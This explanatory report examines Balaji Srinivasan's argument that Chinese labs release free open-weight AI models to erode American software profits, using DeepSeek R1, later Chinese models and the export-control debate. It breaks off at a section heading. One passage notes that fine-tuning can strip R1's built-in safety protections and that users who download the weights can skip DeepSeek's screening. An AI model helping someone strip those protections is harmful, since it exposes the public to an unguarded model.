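# Balaji Srinivasan on the US–China AI race, DeepSeek and Chinese open-source AI

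## Who Balaji Srinivasan is, and what DeepSeek released in January 2025

Balaji Srinivasan is an American technology investor and writer. In March 2025 he argued that Chinese companies give away AI models of a kind that American companies charge for because free models take the profit out of American software, and China earns its money on hardware. Two months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a free model that roughly matched the best product OpenAI then sold.

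Srinivasan is a former chief technology officer of Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, and a former general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Reynolds, 2025, *Balaji Blasts Memecoins, Calling Them 'Zero-Sum Lottery'*). According to Slope of Hope's *Is China About To Wreck Tech?*, he also has a background in electrical engineering and a doctorate from Stanford. His best-known book, *The Network State* (2022), proposes that a community can form online, pool its money to buy land in several places and eventually win diplomatic recognition. In 2024 he founded the Network School, a residential community near Singapore, to try to put some of these ideas into practice.

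These commitments affect how to read Srinivasan's claims about China. *Coinbase's First CTO Says Crypto Will Outlive Silicon Valley* (Okoth, 2026) reports that he warned in January 2026 that taxes and regulation could bring down Silicon Valley's venture capital model and that cryptocurrency networks would succeed it. U.Today's *Crypto vs AI* (2025) covers a related claim, that cryptocurrency can contain the harmful side effects of AI, under the slogan "Crypto makes it real again". Someone who holds these views and recruits people into new internet-based communities stands to gain if American technology companies lose their central place. That is a reason to check Srinivasan's confidence against the evidence, though it does not affect whether the economics are right.

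### Open-weight and closed models

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text and solves problems well, and the developer then saves them in a file. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's o1, keeps that file on its own servers or those of licensed hosts, and customers pay for the amount of text they send and receive over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

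Srinivasan and DeepSeek both call R1 "open source", which slightly overstates how open it is. A programmer can rebuild open-source software from its published code. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a long description of the training, but not the training data, so outsiders can use and modify R1 but can't recreate it from scratch.

The most important difference is control after release. OpenAI can raise the price of o1, correct a fault in it, refuse a customer or switch it off. DeepSeek has no such power over copies of R1 on other people's machines, which would keep working even if it took the file off its website. DeepSeek also chose the MIT licence, which allows anyone to modify and sell the work and has no clause for withdrawing that permission. Nor can DeepSeek keep the price high, since any company with suitable computers can offer R1 to customers in competition with DeepSeek.

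Safeguards are also harder to keep in place. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's researchers Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rated the bare model's safety as moderate, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. Their rating rose when they added the "risk control system" that screens conversations on DeepSeek's official service, but a person who downloads the weights doesn't have to run any such screening. They also concede that fine-tuning, meaning extra training on a small set of new examples, could undo the protections inside the model. Concern has grown as the models have become more capable. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, reports that when another Chinese company released a much stronger open-weight model in July 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". Ball's employer sells closed models, so that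 side of the debate has an interest at stake too.

### The release of R1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou, China, in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that trades using computer models. At the start of 2025, DeepSeek therefore had no outside investors expecting a return, which made it easier to give a product away.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In the release notice, DeepSeek (2025) advertised "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1" and invited readers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Alongside R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the company released six distilled models with between 1.5 and 70 billion. It made them by training open-weight models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) on about 800,000 worked answers, most of which came from an intermediate version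 of R1. The small models matter because few people can run R1 itself. At one byte per parameter, R1 fills about 671 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, while the smallest distilled model fits on a laptop.

R1, like o1, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained its earlier model, V3, to do this through reinforcement learning. For each question in mathematics or programming, the model made 16 attempts, and a simple program checked which were correct. The training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Guo and colleagues used no human-written examples of reasoning at this stage, but the share of problems the model solved on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version's output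 mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added rounds of training on curated examples, followed by more reinforcement learning, to produce R1.

The claim of parity with o1 mostly holds up, though not for every kind of task. These are some of the scores that DeepSeek published:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, % correct | 79.8 | 79.2 |
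| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems, % correct | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software, % resolved | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions, % correct | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, % correct | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming but well behind in plain factual recall. DeepSeek ran its own tests on R1 but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. Soon after the release, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the results in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. It counted o1 ahead on 6 of the 11 measures for which both models had scores, and suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall, since companies tend to publish comparisons that flatter them. Ordinary users saw little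 difference. On 24 January, in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

### Price

R1 was much cheaper to use than o1. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. A million input tokens and a million output tokens would together have cost $75 from OpenAI and $2.74 from DeepSeek, about 27 times less.

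Epoch AI thinks most of the twenty-sevenfold price gap between R1 and o1 came from margins, because DeepSeek sold R1 at close to what it cost to run while OpenAI added a large markup to o1. It could not rule out that some of the gap came from R1 being a more efficient model. If Epoch AI is right about the margins, R1's price mainly threatened OpenAI's profit, and Srinivasan's later argument is about profit on software.

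### What the training cost

The most widely repeated figure in January 2025 was that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which DeepSeek published in December 2024, and it refers to V3, the model R1 was built on. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of its processor for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

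DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure covers only the official training run. It leaves out salaries, overheads, earlier research, and the experiments in which engineers try out and discard designs. It also uses an assumed rent instead of what DeepSeek actually spent on its cluster of 2,048 chips. The figure doesn't include the step from V3 to R1 either, which Epoch AI estimated at about $1 million. In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues put that step at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours at the same $2 an hour. Adding the two official figures gives $5.87 million for the runs that led to R1.

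Many people suspected that even the narrow figure was too low. Epoch AI checked it by estimating how much computation the training required. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), that takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips needed to run at only about 23% of their theoretical speed to finish in the reported time, so the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting.

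The number is credible, then, but it covers only roughly what a team that already had the staff, the chips and the finished design would pay to repeat the run. A lot of commentary compared this cost of one successful run with the yearly budget of an American laboratory, which covers a whole company.

OpenAI separately accused DeepSeek of breaching its terms of service by distilling o1, an episode that the commentary *DeepSeek Don't Panic* follows as it unfolded. Guo and colleagues address part of the accusation. They write that V3's training text consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such material in the last phase of that training. OpenAI's accusation goes further than what they admit, and DeepSeek's own account can't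 establish whether it is true.

### The market fall of 27 January

Share prices fell a week later, on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost a record $600 billion in market value, and losses across the market came to nearly $1 trillion, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*. Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, and by then DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to AI News' *DeepSeek #1 on US App Store, Nvidia stock tanks -17%* (2025).

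Little of the technical news was new that day, but more people were paying attention. The cost figure had been public since December and R1 for a week, and Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients in the open during 2024. The usual explanation of the fall was fear that a strong model trained on few chips meant fewer chip sales in future. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose software R1 undercut most directly, had no publicly traded shares, so the day's losses are very weak evidence of what investors thought free models would do to software profits.

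R1 is long out of date, and DeepSeek is now on its fourth generation of models. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a biology project whose AI agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash. The 75 billion tokens they used cost about $3,300 at list prices; nearly all were repeated text, which DeepSeek bills at a discount. Other Chinese companies have caught up with DeepSeek or passed it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reportedly scored about as well as the leading American models of the time, and Dellinger describes the alarm that followed as a repeat of the alarm over DeepSeek.

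### Srinivasan's first reactions

Other investors reacted immediately. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm where Srinivasan had been a partner, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Hetzner (2025) reported the comparison in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* on the day of the market fall.

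No comment by Srinivasan on R1 from the last twelve days of January has been found, though he may have made one in a post that was later deleted or on a podcast that was never transcribed. On the eve of the release, he was writing about the cryptocurrency token that Donald Trump had just launched, and Reynolds quotes his verdict that such tokens are a "zero-sum lottery". The first remark found dates from 15 February 2025, when Srinivasan wrote on X that DeepSeek "can also just do things". This looks like a play on "you can just do things", a slogan popular with technology founders at the time. It credits the Chinese company with the same boldness but doesn't explain why DeepSeek gave R1 away.

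The earliest full statement of Srinivasan's argument found for this report is a long post on X from 22 March 2025. Nvidia's share price had fallen almost eight weeks earlier, so the post cannot count as a prediction of that fall, and only later events can test the argument.

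## Why Srinivasan thinks China gives its AI models away

On 22 March 2025 the China analyst Damien Ma asked on X for the best explanation of "why China is leaning so hard into open source". Srinivasan answered with the long post "AI Overproduction", which Benzinga's *¿Está China planeando destruir la tecnología de EE. UU.?* reprints in Spanish. He wrote that China wants to commoditize its complements. A company commoditizes a complement when it pushes down the price of a product used with its own, which makes its own product worth more and leaves buyers more to spend on it. A robot, for example, is worth more when the software that runs it is free. In Srinivasan's account the cheap product is AI software and the profitable one is hardware that uses AI. He expected a flood of free Chinese models over the following months, for everything from computer vision to robotics and image generation.

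He offered this as a guess. He was inferring the aim from public statements, he wrote, and he didn't know whether it would succeed.

### The six premises

Srinivasan's argument starts from the fall in American technology shares after DeepSeek's release. They briefly lost about $1 trillion in value, although most of the loss fell on Nvidia, a hardware company. Srinivasan assumed that China had noticed the drop.

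Srinivasan claimed that China is better at exporting physical goods than software, and that it exports them on such a scale that foreign producers go bankrupt. His example was the pressure on German and Japanese carmakers. The comparison with cars is loose, because a carmaker has to pay for steel and labour for every extra car and loses money on each one it sells below cost. An extra copy of a published model costs its developer almost nothing. The developer gives up possible income instead, which makes flooding the market much easier to sustain.

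Srinivasan's fourth reason is prestige. China had long been known as a copier, and DeepSeek made first place in AI look attainable, so reaching it became a matter of national pride. His fifth reason is the speed of adoption at home. Since anyone could install the model, local officials and obscure companies were building it into their systems and posting the results on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, to win praise. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis from August 2026, describes the same rush but calls much of it a fad. Companies that ran the free weights on their own machines paid DeepSeek nothing, but some businesses that joined the rush apparently stayed on as paying customers of its online service.

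The last premise is state backing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Xi Jinping and the premier, Li Qiang, and Srinivasan thought the company probably had unlimited resources by then. Later reports count against this. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) summarizes a leaked transcript in which Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek couldn't train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) it was raising. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript, as Feng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, but an institution that invested in the company told 李 and 温 that it was genuine. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have had unlimited access to Huawei's chips either. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei allotted it 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger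 internet companies.

Srinivasan concluded from these premises that free models let China hurt American technology companies, gain prestige, help its own economy and eliminate the profit margin on AI software worldwide, "at least" at the model level. He was less sure about applications, the products that companies build with models. China would earn its money on cheap but improving hardware, such as smart-home devices, self-driving cars, consumer drones and robot dogs.

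Srinivasan admitted it was surprising that the country of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, had become the country of open-source AI. He attributed this to China's willingness to do whatever wins, including copying a Western value that the West had partly abandoned. DeepSeek built censorship into its models, but people outside China could easily get around it. He took this as a sign that China cares little what foreigners say abroad and in other languages, as long as they don't interfere in its internal affairs. Weak censorship abroad also helps the strategy he describes, since foreign companies would hesitate to build products on a model that refused to discuss Chinese politics.

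### How a free model could raise hardware profits

Suppose, for example, that a buyer will pay at most $1,000 for a household robot together with the model that runs it, and that the robot costs $600 to build.

| | Model costs $300 | Model is free |
|---|---|---|
| Most the maker can charge for the robot | $700 | $1,000 |
| Cost of building it | $600 | $600 |
| Maker's profit | $100 | $400 |

The buyer spends $1,000 either way. The $300 that used to go to the model's developer now goes to the robot's maker, whose profit quadruples.

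This only works if the maker can keep the $300. If ten manufacturers sell similar robots, they will undercut one another until most of the saving reaches the buyer. Chinese manufacturers might then sell more robots, but the fierce price competition in Srinivasan's third premise would keep their margins thin. Robot makers in Germany or the United States can also use the model for free, so China gains an advantage only to the extent that its manufacturers can already build the hardware better or more cheaply.

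Meta offers an American parallel. It earns its money from advertising, so its free Llama models could take business from companies that sell AI without endangering its own main product. Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI*, written in early 2025, doubts that this was Meta's main motive. It argues that Meta could use someone else's models if they became cheap commodities, so the most compelling reasons for releasing Llama were ideological. A company can commoditize a complement without intending to, which is a reason for caution about inferring China's motives from the effects of its models.

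Closed developers are vulnerable because of their fixed costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer spent $1 billion training a model. If it keeps $5 per million tokens after paying for the computers that serve them, it must sell 200 trillion tokens to recover the money, or 2,000 trillion if free competitors force the margin down to $0.50.

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The developer in the example would have to sell about that many tokens at the high margin and nearly ten times as many at the low one. It could do so if the market grew fast enough, and OpenRouter's weekly traffic was 29 times larger than a year earlier. But the developer has to win the extra customers before its model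 goes out of date, and lower prices may not attract them. Liang told investors that at DeepSeek's prices further cuts would barely increase use, because everyone could already afford the service.

### Who pays the laboratories

Most of the companies that release the models don't sell robots or cars. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) sell access to their models. These companies get nothing when a robot maker in Shenzhen earns an extra $300. Giving software away to profit from hardware makes sense for a company that sells both, or for a state that can support one industry to help another.

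A few companies do fit Srinivasan's explanation. Xiaomi makes phones and cars, and *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) lists it among the four Chinese developers with the most-used models on OpenRouter in June 2026. Alibaba rents out computers through its cloud business. In CFR's July 2026 podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, ChinaTalk editor Jordan Schneider pointed out that a free model is good business for a company that also owns the cloud on which customers run it. Alibaba follows Srinivasan's logic, but the product its free models make more valuable is computing power.

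DeepSeek earns money from the model itself. Liang said it sets prices so that a batch of servers pays for itself in about ten months, which he described as a sixfold profit. Outside companies can host the same weights, but he argued that their costs are too high for them to make money at that price, so openness doesn't reduce DeepSeek's income. ChinaTalk cites a February 2025 analysis in which DeepSeek put the profit on R1's paid service at 545% of cost. That conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that R1 sold for close to what it cost to run. If DeepSeek's numbers are right, it charges more for the service than it costs to run, and comparisons with dumping are misplaced, at least on that measure.

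Investors pay for much of the rest. By June 2026 DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside round, as 林 (2026) reports in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. About 20 billion came from Liang, DeepSeek's founder. Tencent, the retailer JD, the battery maker CATL and China's national AI industry fund also took part. The investments by a hardware manufacturer and a state fund give Srinivasan's account some support, but they came well over a year after R1, and Liang was the largest single contributor.

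The evidence of state direction is also much stronger for the period after R1 than before it. Interconnects saw no clear links between Chinese AI companies and the government when R1 was released, and Li Qiang met Liang afterwards. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that by July 2026 Xi was calling for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference. Schneider calls openness an "emergent strategy", which the laboratories adopted for their own reasons and Xi took up later. Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", in The Low Down's translation. ChinaTalk warns against taking that literally, since he was probably trying to reassure them about his finances. Even so, support that came later can't explain why DeepSeek published its weights.

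### Other explanations of Chinese openness

Liang himself gives both principled and commercial reasons. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "Open-source is cultural, not just commercial," and he added that it attracts talent. In the 2026 meeting he said that DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start and that openness gave staff a sense of achievement. He argued that AI was so large that history would discard any company that tried to keep the gains for itself. He was raising money at the time, so these remarks are partly a sales pitch, but they would not have appealed much to investors who wanted a quick return.

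Liang's view of future profits is close to Srinivasan's. He doesn't believe model companies can take most of the profit from AI, because there are too many of them and the differences between them are small. He also expects Chinese AI to be systematically cheaper, like other Chinese goods. But his account doesn't include recovering the money through hardware. Robots come late in his plan, after models that can keep learning and then improve themselves.

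Schneider's simpler explanation is that Chinese models were not very good at first, and making them free was the only way to get anyone to try them. Liang seems to think this applies to at least one competitor, since he told investors that Z.ai's openness felt forced. If Schneider is right, a laboratory should become less open as it catches up. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a counterexample so far, because the company promised to publish the weights even though the model came close to the best American systems. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, too, is likely to keep its most advanced models open.

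A shortage of computing power could explain why stronger laboratories keep publishing their models' weights. Three days after Moonshot unveiled K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets such a company use other people's computers, although he doesn't think the shortage explains everything. Dean Ball of OpenAI also argued in July 2026 that China lacks the computing power to serve customers. Schneider estimates that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much computing power as China.

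This explanation fits Moonshot better than DeepSeek. If Liang is right that outside hosts can't make a profit at DeepSeek's prices, they have little reason to serve its models on a large scale. A shortage of chips also explains only why a company loses few customers by releasing its models openly, and the company still needs another source of income.

The investor Martin Casado has raised a different objection to Srinivasan's account, which is that subsidy and dumping don't require openness. A government that wanted to ruin OpenAI could pay a Chinese company to sell a closed model at a loss. The company would keep control of the model, and foreign competitors couldn't study or copy it. Srinivasan could reply that publishing the weights makes the low price permanent, because neither Washington nor the developer can recall them. That helps anyone who wants to hold prices down, but it doesn't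 show that anyone in Beijing chose openness for that purpose.

Weakness, recruitment and Liang's convictions explain the decisions that led up to R1 better than a plan to sell hardware does, because they gave the laboratories themselves a reason to publish. Srinivasan's explanation is more plausible for 2026, when the Chinese leadership had endorsed openness and seen what it could do.

### How the forecasts have turned out

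The flood of models arrived. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence in June 2026, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5. Liu's *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (2026) describes doubts about Silicon Valley's heavy spending much like those that followed R1. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, and OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December 2026 list GLM 5.4, MiniMax M4 and a small Qwen4 model from Alibaba among the newest models.

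People use these models heavily. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put Chinese open-weight models' share on OpenRouter at under 2% in late 2024 and about 61% among the top models in 2026. In November 2025 only one of the top nine models was Chinese. A year later six were, and Yicai Global's figures give them 111 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens (53%), against 19 trillion for the three American models. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for 80 trillion. However, OpenRouter covers only a small, price-conscious part of the market and leaves out the companies' own services, the big cloud platforms and consumer apps such as ChatGPT.

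The Chinese lead is smaller when measured by spending. Software implementation attracts more spending on OpenRouter than any other type of task. 陈 (2026) reports in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending in November 2026, while Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. Many customers will evidently pay more for a better model. In June, Gordon found that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, while DeepSeek charged $3.48 for V4 Pro, about a fourteenth as much. The difference in cost per task can be smaller, because a cheaper model may need more tokens.

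Closed developers' revenue has grown rapidly. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). It then took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter alone, mostly from selling tokens, which was about 12 times as much as a year earlier (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). That is about $184 million a day, while Liang hoped DeepSeek would earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in all of 2026.

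Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, however, showed a net loss of $80.7 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. MarketWatch attributes the lack of profit in the third quarter to the cost of computing, and the company owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power. Srinivasan could therefore still be right that closed developers might struggle to recover their fixed costs. So far, though, the pressure on Anthropic's profits has come from its own spending, and free Chinese models haven't stopped it from charging high prices or finding customers.

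We know least about hardware, where Srinivasan expected China to make its money. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that China leads in batteries and in industrial and humanoid robots, and that it is on track to produce about 45% of the world's manufacturing value added by 2030. But they give no sales figures for products that use AI, and China led in batteries before DeepSeek existed. Supporting Srinivasan's account would take evidence that Chinese makers of robots, cars or drones earn more because AI models have become free, and none has turned up.

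## Competing with China, and the dispute over export controls

In posts on X in March and April 2025, Srinivasan argued that the West's problem was its own loss of competitiveness, not competition from China. He opposed tariffs because they raise costs for American manufacturers, and he thought deregulation would help those manufacturers more. He also thought visa limits would shrink the pool of talent they hire from. He had reluctantly concluded that China was improving in software faster than the West was improving in hardware.

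He discussed these themes again with Dan Wang, whose book *Breakneck* contrasts a China run by engineers with an America run by lawyers. Their Network State Podcast episode, *The Engineering State vs The Lawyerly State with Dan Wang* (2026), came out in January, but they probably recorded it in early October 2025, because Wang mentions that OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 had appeared the week before. Srinivasan thought that AI models had "sort of topped out", but they have improved enormously since. By December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treated AI that improves itself as central to the American debate over technology controls.

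### Tariffs, deregulation and talent

Srinivasan told Wang that American trade policy amounts to "the US sanctioning itself". If an American company builds a robot for $600, including $200 of imported parts, a 25% tariff on the parts adds $50 to its costs. The tariff may protect the company at home, where it also applies to Chinese robots, but in Brazil the Chinese rival pays no American tariff, so the American company is $50 less competitive. Srinivasan cares most about such neutral markets, where he says Chinese products win. A listener's notes on an August 2025 podcast, *Balaji on the State of AI/AGI, Bitcoin and America's Incoming Collapse* (2025), record his estimate that China gets only 15% of its revenue from the United States. If tariffs halved that share, China would keep more than 92% of its revenue.

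Wang agreed that the tariffs Trump announced in April 2025 were doing damage, and said American manufacturers had cut about 40,000 jobs since then. That is a third of one percent of the sector's 12 million jobs, over about six months, so it's weak evidence either way.

Tariffs can't do much about a free model, whatever they do for robots. A tariff is usually a percentage of the price, so the tariff on a free model would be zero, and a downloaded file doesn't pass through a port where one could be collected.

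Deregulation would mainly help with hardware, where Srinivasan expects the profit to go. He proposed a special zone in Texas where Elon Musk could build "at the speed of physics, not permits", but he admitted that many Democrats and Republicans now dislike Musk. Permits are probably only part of the problem. Wang pointed out that Apple spent ten years considering an electric car and gave up, while Xiaomi was selling one within four years of announcing it. He blamed a financial system that gives enormous valuations to highly profitable companies, most of which make software. If free models destroyed those profits, as Srinivasan expects, American investors would have less reason to prefer software to factories.

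Talent matters more directly to AI models. Anthropic's sales suggest that customers will pay a high price for a better model even when a free one is available, and turning researchers away makes it harder for a country's companies to keep their models ahead. Srinivasan complained to Wang that the United States was denying visas and cutting research money, including the mathematician Terence Tao's, while China had created a new K visa to attract foreign technologists. Wang doubted that many people would use it. He said that plenty of Chinese researchers still badly wanted to work in Silicon Valley, though he thought American hostility might change that. He was as critical of American policy on this point as Srinivasan was, and called the deportation of South Korean engineers who were building a battery plant a horrible own goal.

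### Bitcoin and community

Srinivasan's advice on deregulation and visas was meant for Washington, but by the time he spoke to Wang, he doubted that the United States would survive much longer "as a coherent political entity". He expected the dollar to fail, Democrats and Republicans to separate, and both to turn on technology workers, who would scatter around the world. He wanted them to build something that was "neither China nor America, but the Internet", with Bitcoin as its money and new communities that people choose to join.

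He thinks China can't easily copy these things. China "can copy the physical, but the digital is harder", he told Wang, and he said the country modifies other people's software more than it originates its own. Cryptocurrency is especially hard for Beijing to adopt because it gives power to individuals at the expense of the state. Cryptography enforces the rules, and no government can overrule it by force.

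This is hard to reconcile with his argument about AI. Language models are digital products, and Chinese companies now make some of the best. Srinivasan also told Wang that China was more likely to produce AI that understands the physical world, because its cars, drones and robots collect the necessary data. His position is consistent only if by "digital" he means products whose value depends on being outside any government's control. Bitcoin fits that description, and an open-weight model partly fits it once other people have copies.

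Bitcoin doesn't help AI developers compete with free models, because they still have to recover their training costs, whichever currency their customers pay in. Community is a better solution for some businesses, because nobody can download trusted colleagues or a place to live. An organisation that sells these things gains when the AI its members use is free. Srinivasan runs such an organisation, the Network School, so free Chinese models lower the price of a complement to his own product. OpenAI and Anthropic don't benefit in this way, because the model is their product.

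Wang called Bitcoin at least as fictitious as anything in the American economy and wasn't sure it could survive if Washington and Beijing both tried to crush it. He also rejected the forecast of an American collapse. He expects a long contest in which whichever country is ahead becomes overconfident and makes mistakes, as he thinks Xi Jinping did after 2020 by attacking technology companies and the property sector and keeping COVID lockdowns for too long. Technologists who expect an American collapse have a reason to leave. But if Wang is right, better visa and industrial policy would do more good, and Srinivasan's advice from spring 2025 is more useful than what he said later.

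He also gave the spread of Chinese models as a reason Silicon Valley matters less. Citing Martin Casado, he said that about 80% of new startups use open Chinese models, "depending on how you count". The qualification matters because 80% of the startups that use open models would be a much smaller share of all startups.

### What Srinivasan has said about export controls

Only one direct statement by Srinivasan on chip controls has turned up, and it dates from 2022. On 7 October that year, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Eleven days later, Srinivasan (2022) recommended *Picking an Economic Fight With China is Unwise*, in which the economist Pilkington (2022) attacks the policy. Srinivasan called it a "strong piece" and quoted its central claim that if America restricts companies that use its technology, "firms will shy away from using American technology".

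Pilkington also argued that the ban would fail to achieve its military aim. In an extract reprinted in *Pilkington on Chips* (2022), he says that Russia seems able to build hypersonic missiles without American chips, that China could learn from Russia if it needed to, and that a black market would supply whatever was missing. He expected the American chip industry, meanwhile, to lose its largest foreign market and cut its investment. Smuggling did follow, but the predicted "havoc" hasn't reached Nvidia, the company with the most to lose. Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion just before its record fall in January 2025, more than two years after the ban. The AI boom may have hidden the cost of lost Chinese sales, but Nvidia wasn't short of money to invest.

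No statement by Srinivasan has been found on the chip rules since then, on the American restrictions on AI models in 2026, or on proposals to ban Chinese models. His dislike of tariffs suggests that he would oppose all of these, but the inference is not very strong for chips. Tariffs make American manufacturers pay more for their parts, while chip controls withhold an input from Chinese competitors, so someone who fears Chinese overproduction could consistently oppose tariffs and favour chip controls. The 2022 post is better evidence of his view of chip controls than anything he has said about trade.

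### The case for restricting chips

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument for controls in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025. He observed that models improve fairly predictably as developers spend more computing power on training them. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same performance for less, and Amodei put the saving at roughly a factor of four per year. Companies spend the savings on training a still better model instead of buying fewer chips, because the better model is worth so much more. On this view, an efficient Chinese laboratory needs chips as much as an inefficient one does and gets more out of each.

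Amodei then argued that DeepSeek's low costs fit the usual trend. V3, the model underneath R1, came out about a year after the American models people compared it to, so the trend alone would make it about four times cheaper to train. He also judged V3 somewhat worse than those models, which he thought accounted for perhaps another factor of two. Together these would make it about eight times cheaper, and he thought DeepSeek had done no better than that. He credited the company with real innovations, but he thought what was new was that a Chinese company had been the one to achieve the expected cost reduction.

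Amodei also did not accept that R1 proved the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, many more than the 2,048 Hopper-generation H800s it used for V3's final training run. He thought it had bought some before the US government banned them, bought others that were still legal, and very likely got the rest from smugglers. A country can gather tens of thousands of chips in these ways, but he expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would need millions, and that it would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. If the controls worked, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead, since AI could help build better AI.

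Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei has a commercial reason to want it short of chips. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, reached a similar conclusion that week, arguing that lifting the controls would be a "huge victory" for China and DeepSeek (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*).

Later evidence supports part of this case. Liang's admission about how large a model DeepSeek could train and Moonshot's lack of capacity after unveiling Kimi K3 point to a shortage of computing power. China still makes far fewer AI chips than its rivals. StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* puts production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, at 10 to 13 times that of Chinese factories. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, former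 State Department official Chris McGuire rejects Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

But K3 came close to the best American models despite the chip shortage. So far, the shortage seems to have limited how many customers Chinese companies can serve more than how good their models are. It may also have encouraged them to publish their models' weights, as Kyle Chan suggested. If so, American chip controls have contributed to the many free models that threaten American software profits.

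### Whether the controls made China self-reliant

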